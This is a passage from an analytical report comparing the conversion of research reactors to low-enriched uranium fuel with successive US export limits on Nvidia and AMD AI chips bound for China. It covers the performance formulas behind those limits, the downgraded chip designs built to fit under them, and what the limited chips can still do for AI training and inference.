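These are rough figures. Most come from a simple rule that enrichment can fall in proportion as density rises, and they don't account for cooling limits or the detailed pattern of neutrons in the core. (The FRM II estimate for the denser silicide also assumes a larger volume of fuel.)

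Later work on the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge suggests that denser fuel is not the only option, although the table makes it look that way. The fuel layer in the reactor's curved plates varies in thickness across each plate, which is very difficult to reproduce with foil. In 2019 Oak Ridge switched its plans to LEU silicide because it wasn't clear that anyone could make the foil version economically. One of its studies found that even 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre could be enough if the fuelled part of each plate were about 5 centimetres longer, provided that manufacturers could meet the tolerances and that the fuel qualified for the reactor's harsh conditions. Such a design would also need more power.

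### What reactor users would lose

For the high-performance reactors, engineers expected some loss of flux even with uranium-molybdenum. The National Research Council gives their calculations and the remedies they planned:

| Reactor | Expected loss of performance | Planned remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | 10–15% | Raise power from 85 to 100 megawatts |
| University of Missouri | 15% | Raise power from 10 to 12 megawatts and vary the thickness of the fuel layer |
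| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 5–10% | Raise power from 6 to 7 megawatts |
| National Bureau of Standards Reactor, Maryland | 10% | Improve the cold source, which slows neutrons for beam experiments |
| Advanced Test Reactor | 5–10% | None identified at the time |

These are predictions, since none of the five had converted. The Council reports that, with these losses, the American reactors could still serve all their current uses even without the remedies, but could do less work. Demand already exceeded what the reactors could supply.

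The power increases would restore the neutrons that users would otherwise lose. Three of the reactors had cooling systems that could handle the extra heat, but a reactor running at 20 percent higher power also splits about 20 percent more atoms. By the 1980 criterion of flux per unit of power, its performance would still have fallen. *HFIR High Power HEU Neutronics Analyses* revises the figure for the Oak Ridge reactor to about 12 percent, since with silicide it would need 95 megawatts to match its present performance at 85. Oak Ridge has proposed a test run on HEU at the higher power to prove that the reactor can operate safely there. If it can, HEU at 95 megawatts would presumably produce more neutrons than LEU at the same power, so users would still miss a possible improvement by converting.

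The Grenoble reactor stood to lose 5 to 10 percent of the brightness of its neutron beams at important positions, even after its designers had lengthened the fuelled part of the core. The Council suggests running some experiments for longer to compensate, and says this would not affect the total number. That seems optimistic, because an instrument with no spare time would have to run fewer experiments if some took longer.

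Performance losses could be larger where only less dense fuel was available. According to a study of a 2.5-megawatt reactor at the Moscow Engineering and Physics Institute, replacing 90 percent enriched fuel with an existing Russian LEU fuel of 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre would reduce flux by 20 to 30 percent in the fuel region and 10 to 20 percent in the surrounding reflector. The core would also need two to four more assemblies.

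### What the new fuel would cost

A reactor's annual fuel cost depends on the price of each assembly and the number it uses. An LEU assembly that holds more uranium-235 than the HEU assembly it replaces may last longer, and using fewer assemblies can offset a higher price for each one.

BWXT, the company that makes fuel for the American research reactors, estimated in 2012 that monolithic assemblies would cost more to fabricate than HEU assemblies for every reactor it considered, from 13 percent more for MIT to 115 percent more for the High Flux Isotope Reactor. By 2014 it had lowered its estimates. It expected monolithic assemblies to cost 5 percent less than HEU ones for MIT and 1 percent less for the Advanced Test Reactor, but 20 percent more for the National Bureau of Standards Reactor, 28 percent more for Missouri and 81 percent more for the High Flux Isotope Reactor.

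The revised figures are probably too low. They leave out the cost of the cast alloy, scrap, shipping, waste and changing the production line. They also assume that BWXT would lose no more foils and plates to defects than it does with HEU fuel, and the National Academies call that assumption "likely to be overly optimistic" because the process is more complicated.

Oak Ridge's switch to silicide makes the estimate for its High Flux Isotope Reactor obsolete and may raise costs for the other reactors. The High Flux Isotope Reactor accounted for about a third of BWXT's research reactor work, and the Advanced Test Reactor for about half. The National Academies warned that without a qualified fuel for those two, the cost per plate for the remaining three would increase dramatically, because the fixed costs would be spread over far fewer plates. Losing only one of the two should raise the cost per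 plate by less.

### Fuel qualification up to 2026

European developers have also returned to silicide. In 2015 they began looking for ways to fit more of it into a plate by raising the density from 4.8 to about 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre, thickening the fuel layer, or both. Under the National Academies' rule, BR2 would still need uranium enriched to about 24 percent at a density of 5.3, so a thicker layer or another change to the core would have to make up the difference.

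Silicide fuel also has limits at high power. *Microstructure of U3Si2 fuel plates submitted to a high heat flux* describes a test in the BR2 reactor of plates with 5.1 and 6.1 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The researchers chose severe conditions, with the cladding surface at 180 to 200 °C, and stopped the test after the second cycle because the plates' surfaces had degraded and the plates were leaking fission products.

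Later tests in BR2 were more encouraging. *Swelling behavior of high density U3Si2 dispersion fuel* reports that four plates with densities of 4.8 to 5.6 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre were irradiated successfully until about 80 percent of the uranium-235 at the most heavily irradiated points had been consumed. South Korean researchers tested their own version at 5.3 grams. World Nuclear News' *KAERI completes irradiation tests for high-density research reactor fuel* reports that it reached a peak heat flux of 470 watts per square centimetre, more than three times that of IRIS-1, and that a visual inspection found nothing abnormal.

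BR2 then ran three complete LEU assemblies for two operating cycles (World Nuclear News, *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel*). After these trials, BR2's director said that the reactor's owner, SCK CEN, could regard the French company Framatome as a qualified supplier, and SCK CEN signed a supply contract with Framatome (World Nuclear News, *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*). In April 2026 SCK CEN submitted its safety case for the high-density silicide fuel to the Belgian regulator (Dalton, 2026, *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel At Belgium's BR2*). An Argonne engineer described the fuel qualification and safety analysis as complete (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*). SCK CEN hopes for approval in 2027.

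In 2016 the National Academies estimated that a denser silicide would take 5 to 10 years and uranium-molybdenum for high-power reactors 15 to 20. The silicide estimate has been fairly accurate so far, but uranium-molybdenum remains much further from use. On a European scale of technical readiness, where 9 means routine operation, Holmström and colleagues gave ordinary silicide a 9, denser silicide a 7, and both forms of uranium-molybdenum a 5 for work in Europe. They wrote that dispersed uranium-molybdenum was no longer a primary choice for the European high-power reactors, more than twenty years after its first full-sized plates failed.

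American work on monolithic fuel has gone further. In *Microstructurally Validated Stable and Predictable Swelling in Low-Enriched Uranium Monolithic U-10Mo Fuel*, Hanson, Salvato and colleagues found that irradiated miniature plates had swelled in a stable and predictable way, which the fuel must do to qualify. But most of the earlier evidence came from plates made in laboratories. According to *Status of LEU U-10Mo Monolithic Fuel Testing and Qualification Efforts*, the program must test commercially made miniature plates, full-sized plates and whole fuel elements to confirm that they behave the same way before it seeks qualification through the NRC. The NNSA has sent the NRC a preliminary report on the fuel, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that a preliminary safety analysis found that the MIT reactor could run on it safely. MIT still has to submit a final analysis once it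 has the NRC's comments and the remaining test results.

FRM II also needs monolithic fuel. In November 2026 Framatome announced that it had made the first two plates at their final dimensions, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). The plates contain depleted uranium, which has even less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so they demonstrate the manufacturing process but not the fuel's behavior in a reactor. Framatome will next build a test assembly with LEU plates, and irradiation is due to begin in 2028.

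## Performance limits in chip export rules

The reactor conversion program has used the same 20 percent enrichment limit since 1978, while limits on AI chips have lasted a year or two. Since October 2022, the US government has used four different sets of measurements to restrict chips going to China. Nvidia responded to the first two with products just below the limits. Each time, the company kept most of the capabilities that the limits did not measure, and the government's next step was partly a response.

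The first three limits determine whether an exporter needs a licence. The fourth, from January 2026, determines which applications officials review case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200, for example, still needs a licence because it is far above the October 2023 limit.

### Calculating the score

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

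TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip could theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, is the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rules use its highest score.

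Weighting operations by bit length makes different number formats comparable. Many accelerators do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an unweighted count would depend on the format. With the weighting, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both score 4,800.

Data sheets need some care, because Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a trick in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rules count only dense arithmetic, without the skipping, which halves the H100's advertised 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second to about 989.5 trillion. From the published specifications, then:

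H100: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

H200: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP) because they use the same processor. The H200 has more and faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of either chip.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

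The table compares the limits with the chips' specifications. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second, and a dash means the rule sets no limit. The chip figures are for the versions built for multi-chip servers, and their interconnect figures cover the direct links between chips.

| Limit or chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022:** licence needed at both | 4,800 | — | — | 600 |
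| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (downgraded) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (downgraded) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| **October 2023:** upper tier | 4,800 | — | — | — |
| or | 1,600 | 5.92 | — | — |
| **October 2023:** lower tier | 2,400 | 1.6 | — | — |
| or | 1,600 | 3.2 | — | — |
| H20 (downgraded) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| **April 2025:** licence needed at either, or a combination | — | — | 4,000 (the H20's) | 900 (the H20's) |
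| **January 2026:** case-by-case review below both | 21,000 | — | 6,500 | — |
| H200 (older generation) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The first limit, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Both numbers match Nvidia's A100 so closely that officials probably had it in mind.

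The interconnect condition presumably reflected the needs of large training runs. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and did not reduce the speed of AI arithmetic. The rule also counted a chip's connection to its host computer, which adds about 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, but both chips stayed below the threshold of 600. Under this rule, the H800 could go to China without a licence even though it scored more than three times the arithmetic threshold.

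The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so Nvidia could not have complied by slowing them with a software setting that a customer might reverse.

The rule did not count memory bandwidth, because it excluded transfers to and from "volatile memories", the working memory that a chip reads while it calculates.

### October 2023: the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some chips not covered by the first limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. It removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, so a chip with a score of 4,800 needed a licence whatever the speed of its links. The new test covered the A800 and H800, but it also allowed Nvidia's next chip for China to have full-speed links again.

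A limit on performance scores alone would have left an obvious way round it, since a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The performance density test, which divides a chip's score by its area, was meant to prevent this. Suppose a company splits a design that scores 6,400 on 800 square millimetres into four chips that each score 1,600 on 200 square millimetres. Each chip is well below the 4,800 limit, but its density is still 8, and the rule also restricts chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Splitting the design into five would avoid the density test, because each chip would score only 1,280, but the buyer would have more chips to connect.

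The rule created two tiers. Data-centre chips in the upper tier needed a licence, and the Bureau reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. Exporters could ship those in the lower tier to China if they notified the Bureau and it did not object within 25 days. Chips below both tiers needed neither a licence nor a notification under this rule.

The H20 falls just below the lower tier. Its score of 2,368 is under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under 3.2. Nvidia kept the density low by using a full-sized H100-class piece of silicon for about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic. At the H100's density, that much arithmetic would fit on roughly 120 square millimetres, but any chip with the H20's score needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under 3.2. The rule doesn't count silicon made with older, flat transistors, so a company can't lower a chip's density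 by adding an older component to the package. It does count modern silicon that contributes little or no arithmetic.

Nvidia did not reduce the H20's performance in any area the rule no longer limited. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the H800's, and its memory is about 19 percent faster than the H100's. The fast memory makes the H20 better suited to inference than one would expect from its TPP.

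Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 line as explicitly designed to comply with the earlier restrictions. There was nothing improper in this, since a published threshold more or less gives companies a reason to design to it. Reactor fuel makers also work up to their limit when they enrich uranium to 19.75 percent. They have less room than chip designers to preserve the dangerous property, however, because enrichment is a large part of what makes uranium usable in a bomb, while arithmetic speed is only one of the qualities that make a chip useful for AI.

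### April 2025: memory and links

The government next targeted the capabilities that the H20 had kept. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that officials had informed it on April 9, 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth "or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. According to Fortune (2025), the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

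Nvidia had designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit existing limits, but in this case officials used an existing product's specifications as the limit. The notice, as Nvidia describes it, gives no numerical threshold and no formula for the "combination", so it is hard to tell how officials would treat a chip with slightly slower memory and slightly slower links. This vagueness makes it harder to design a chip just under the limit, but it also leaves honest exporters less certain of what the law allows.

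The new requirement made sense only as an addition to the old one, because by itself it would have missed the H800. That chip does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but its memory and links are both slower. The October 2023 rule already covered the H800. Together, the two requirements restricted chips with fast arithmetic, memory or links.

### January 2026: the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip has to be under both limits, so a company can't qualify a very fast processor by giving it slow memory. Under the October 2022 rules, by contrast, one weak specification was enough to keep a chip from being restricted.

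The Bureau also defined memory bandwidth to include connections to memory inside and outside the chip's package, unless the exporter has already counted the connection as interconnect. A designer therefore cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package. Interconnect bandwidth has no ceiling, but exporters must report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power consumption.

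The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is at about three-quarters of each ceiling. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of about 20,900, which is almost exactly at the TPP ceiling. "The H200's class" is a fair description of what the rule allows, but the MI325X is the more powerful of the two named chips.

Neither is a downgraded chip. Nvidia built the H200 for customers everywhere, and it is now an older-generation chip because Nvidia has released its successor, the B200. The B200 scores about 36,000 and reads its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, both well above the ceilings.

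A downgraded chip has one capability cut sharply and others left at or near the level of the best products. An older-generation chip keeps the balance its designers wanted, so it is useful for the same range of work as when it was new. The H200, an older-generation chip, is also far faster at arithmetic than the H20, a downgraded one.

The 2026 rule makes it difficult to design a new chip for the Chinese market just below the ceilings. According to the Bureau's summary, the policy covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The required certifications do not repeat that date, but exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The volume cap is probably a stronger obstacle, because it limits a product's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States, so a chip made only for China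 would have an allowance of zero.

### Fixed and trailing limits

The 2022 and 2023 limits are fixed, while the best chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continues, a chip held at one level will be about a quarter as fast as the best one after three years, even if the two began equal. A fixed limit therefore becomes more severe each year, which gives buyers a growing reason to look for another supplier.

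Over time, a fixed performance limit also starts to catch ordinary products. The October 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not want the new parameters to cover more and more of these chips in future. The US government had a similar problem with an earlier measure of computer speed. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that officials replaced that measure because it had not kept up with advances in computer design. The old measure treated systems built from cheap, widely available processors the same as specialized high-end machines.

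The alternative is a limit that stays a certain distance behind the best chips. If chip speed kept doubling every 1.43 years and permitted chips were always two years behind the newest, they would do arithmetic at a bit under 40 percent of the newest chips' speed. That ratio would stay roughly constant, while the permitted speed would rise at the same rate as the newest chips' speed.

The 2026 rule follows the spirit of a trailing limit. When announcing it, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the limit itself is fixed, because nothing in the rule raises the 21,000 figure when a new generation of chips arrives. Officials would have to raise it themselves, and each time they would have to decide again how far exported chips should lag behind the newest ones.

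The performance limits have already moved a long way. The October 2023 rule presumes refusal for China at a score of 4,800. A rule issued 27 months later lifted that presumption for the H200, which scores 3.3 times as much. If 4,800 had marked the point at which a chip becomes dangerous, as a critical mass does for uranium, the change would be very hard to defend. It is easier to defend if the purpose is to keep American users ahead, which is closer to the Bureau of Industry and Security's justification. The Bureau wrote that the later rule's conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding the capabilities or supply of the United States.

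### Conditions on a sale

A chip below both ceilings qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies several other points, the first of which concern the hardware. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more capable than the application describes. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, and may test a representative sample. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

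Chips sent to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Most advanced chips come from factories in Asia, so in practice they have to travel to the United States and back across the Pacific. (The government raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds in parallel with the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).)

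A second group of conditions protects American buyers. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for the product or for the company's other advanced chips. It also has to show that production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

The rule also caps the volume of exports to China. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau describes the cap as 50 percent of the units shipped to American customers, but the regulation itself applies the 50 percent to total TPP, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single model with fixed specifications, the two measures give the same limit. If American customers had received 600,000 chips, up to 300,000 could go to China.

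Such a cap loosely resembles the one Hafstad proposed for uranium, since weaker chips also add up. But his cap was an absolute quantity for each country, whereas this one grows with American sales and applies to each product separately. Two companies with eligible chips would have two allowances, and the rule sets no overall ceiling on the computing power China may import.

The last group of requirements restricts how the chips are used. The exporter has to confirm that they are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Many customers would rent the chips out over the internet, so the exporter has to obtain the buyer's procedures for screening remote users and give the Bureau a list of intended users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless the Bureau authorizes it, a buyer that rents out computing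 may not give anyone undisclosed in the application the parameters of a model trained on the chips. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security.

These promises about how a chip will later be used in China are much harder to check than its hardware specifications, such as memory bandwidth, which a laboratory can measure in an afternoon. The Bureau reserves the right to verify the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but much of the evidence about use would have to come from the buyer.

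A limit on exports to one country is also weak because that country's companies can buy or use the chips elsewhere. By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security was citing reports that Chinese companies bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres outside China, and it extended the licence requirement to many more countries. It tightened the rules on access abroad again in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five additional countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

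## What limited chips can still do

An H20 can generate text for a single user slightly faster than an H100, but it needs nearly seven times as long to train a model. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of the H100's but kept its memory fast, so the chip's usefulness depends on the task.

### The roofline model

Engineers call the earlier formula for a chip's attainable speed, min(P, B × I), the roofline model. Its graph slopes upward where memory bandwidth (B) limits speed and is flat where peak arithmetic speed (P) does. A task's operations per byte (I) determine which part of the graph it falls on.

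The H20 can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 4.0 terabytes a second from its memory. The H100's figures are 989 trillion and 3.35 terabytes. For a task that performs 20 operations per byte, the speeds in trillions of operations a second are:

H20: min(148, 4.0 × 20) = 80

H100: min(989, 3.35 × 20) = 67

For a task that performs 500 operations per byte:

H20: min(148, 4.0 × 500) = 148

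H100: min(989, 3.35 × 500) = 989

The H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100 at the first task and has 15 percent of its speed at the second. The H20's arithmetic rate stops rising at 148/4.0, or 37 operations per byte. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) gives the same figure, and 295 for the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100. The H20 stays ahead until about 44 operations per byte, because the H100 is still limited by its memory bandwidth at 37.

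| Operations per byte | H20 | H100 or H800 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 67 | 96 |
| 44 | 148 | 147 | 211 |
| 100 | 148 | 335 | 480 |
| 500 | 148 | 989 | 989 |

The H200, an older-generation chip, beats the H20 in every row. The H800 looks identical to the H100 because the roofline describes one chip working alone, and the cut that mattered for AI was to the links between chips. (Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which AI work hardly uses.)

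The advertised figures are upper limits. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, tested a cluster of H20s and measured 81 percent of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89 percent of the advertised 8-bit arithmetic speed.

### Training, reading and writing

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. *Compression Trinity* (2026) places pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, firmly under the flat part of the roofline, where arithmetic speed is the limit and the H20 performs worst.

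Reading a prompt is similar, at roughly 1,000 operations per byte by Liu's estimate. In Liu's example, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 needs some 606 trillion operations to read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H20s would take at least 256 milliseconds and 16 H100s at least 38. One user would hardly notice the difference, but a company with millions of users would need nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s to read their prompts.

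The H20 does well at generating text. In a simple model, a chip using 16-bit parameters performs about one operation per byte for each conversation in progress. By that estimate, the H20 keeps its lead until it is serving about 44 conversations at once.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that serving more people at once doesn't reduce how much of each conversation's working record has to be reread. Memory therefore limits this part of the work however many conversations run together, which widens the range of work that limited chips can still do.

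The other feature is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of a model into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Different conversations need different experts, so the chips fetch most of the model even though each token uses only a small part of it. For 64 conversations on 16 H20s, Liu calculates about 11 operations per byte, far below the H20's 8-bit balance point of 74. Arithmetic would become the limit only at about 225 conversations, but in the arrangement Liu examined, the chips would run out of memory at about 70.

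### The H20 in service

Before the H20 shipped, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that it would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* later repeated the figure, giving 20 percent more tokens per second at peak and a 25 percent shorter delay between tokens when few users share the chip. The H20 has almost exactly 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the figure describes the chip's best case.

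Results from large services look quite different. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs the DeepSeek-R1 model on H20s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the rates DeepSeek achieved on H800s, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s. In tokens per second for each chip:

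| Chip | Reading prompts | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,060 | 714 |
| H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H100 | about 6,540 | about 2,790 |

The H20 generated about a quarter as much text as the H100. The comparison is rough, because Ant's prompts were twice as long as those in the H100 test, and the two systems used different software and had different response-time targets. But adjusting for these differences seems unlikely to turn the H20's fourfold deficit into a 20 percent lead.

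The most likely explanation is the number of users. To reach 714 tokens a second, Ant had each chip serve 48 conversations at once, or 768 across a group of 16, well past the point at which Liu expects arithmetic speed to matter. Ant's test of speculative decoding shows the effect directly. In this technique, a small helper guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass, using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. Longer guesses raised the H20's output from 43 to 52 tokens a second with one conversation, but cut output by about 18 percent with 32 conversations per chip, because the units were already busy.

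For a single user, the H20 still competes with chips two years newer. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on a server with eight H20s of a later version, which has 141 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 96. The server generated up to 271 tokens a second, against a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's B300, which has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed in the number formats used. In the fastest configuration, the server had enough memory for only one conversation with a prompt of a million tokens.

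Better software also raised output on chips that were already in place. In a busier setting, the same project went from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip. Even the A800, the oldest of the downgraded chips, can run a current model. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept running out of memory on A800s, which can't do arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers. An AI agent found the faulty step and rewrote it to convert the numbers a small block at a time.

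### Why generation became more valuable

In 2023, fast memory could have looked like the chip equivalent of denser reactor fuel, because customers valued it for running finished models and it seemed to add little to anyone's ability to build new ones.

That changed with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and tend to do better when they write more. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also generate a lot of text, such as plans, code, commands and corrections, though they read a lot too, which suits the H20 less. A chip that generates text quickly used to only make the service cheaper, but now it also makes a model more capable in use.

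Generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls the speed of producing these attempts a critical bottleneck. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that producing them took nearly 70 percent of the total time on average. While the last few, very long attempts finish, the chips do little except fetch parameters from memory.

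An H20 is still not a good chip for the whole job. Suppose a reinforcement learning run takes 100 hours on H100s, 70 of them spent generating. On the same number of H20s, generation would take about 59 hours if memory were the limit throughout. The other 30 hours would become about 200 if they were limited by arithmetic, for a total of about 259. But if a developer generated on H20s and adjusted the parameters on stronger chips, the total would be about 89 hours, ignoring the time needed to copy the updated model across. A company with a few stronger chips therefore has a use for many H20s.

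### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

The best-documented case of training on limited chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens used most of those chip-hours and took about 54 days.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain how they coped with the H800's slower links. During training they avoided splitting individual multiplications among chips, which would have needed constant traffic over those links. They scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit, and they fitted each server with eight fast network cards. They also changed the model itself to reduce the data crossing the network. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, and DeepSeek allowed those eight to sit on no more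 than four servers.

The slower links still took computing power away from training, because up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication. The training run nevertheless reached about 43 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That is good even for unrestricted chips, although the figure is inflated because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. The slower links made more work for DeepSeek's engineers, but don't seem to have stopped them from doing anything.

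People have concluded more from this case than it supports. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, to reach comparable or worse performance. Most of that gap comes from the design of the two models. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, and the saving would have been just as large on H100s. DeepSeek-V3's well-known training cost of $5.576 million is its chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the model afterwards, as Allen told the US House science committee in written testimony.

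DeepSeek also had fewer chips than it wanted. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. The company's chief executive said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What later Chinese models used

Evidence about training on H20s is thinner. *The H20 Problem*, a critique by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, infers from Tencent's reports that the company probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. If so, the chip can be used to train a large model, but this is little evidence of how efficient the training was.

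The leading models of 2026 may be weak evidence of what limited chips can do. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group for traces of their initial values, which depend on the hardware that generated them. Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that the United States bars from China. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, the generation that includes the H20 and H800 but also the banned H100. The method identifies the chips that generated the initial values, which suggests but does not prove that Blackwell chips also did the training.

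An analyst at the research firm Omdia says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, which they may smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. A White House adviser has said that Moonshot used such chips in Thailand. Nvidia called an earlier report of smuggling by DeepSeek far-fetched.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's parameters match Blackwell, but engineers have it running on export-limited A800s. If that is typical, limited chips may now be used mostly to run models trained on stronger chips.

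### The price of using more chips

Matching one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic takes 989/148, or about 6.7, H20s. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. If H20s ran at the same share of their peak speed as the H800s did, 2,048 of them would need almost a year for the same work, and finishing in 54 days would take about 13,700.

The Institute for Progress cites orders for about 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, or roughly $12,300 each. At that price, 6.7 of them cost about $82,000, while most estimates of the H100's price have been between $25,000 and $40,000. The buyer also needs more servers, network equipment and floor space.

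An H20 is rated to draw up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700. Matching one H100 with H20s therefore takes about 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much power. The chips in the larger cluster would draw about 5.5 megawatts, compared with 1.4 for DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. The extra power would be a real expense, but it would not stop a large company or a government.

The effect of communication is harder to estimate. In the simplest way of dividing up training, each group of chips works on its own share of the text and then exchanges its adjustments to the model with all the others, so more groups mean more total traffic. The H20 has faster links than the H800 within a server, but Ant's H20 servers had half as much network capacity between servers as a typical H800 server. When Ant spread a busy service over 32 H20s instead of 16, output per chip fell from 675 to 585 tokens a second because more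 of the traffic had to leave the server. Zhao and colleagues also note that the chance of a failure somewhere rises in proportion to the size of the system, and a failure can force a costly restart.

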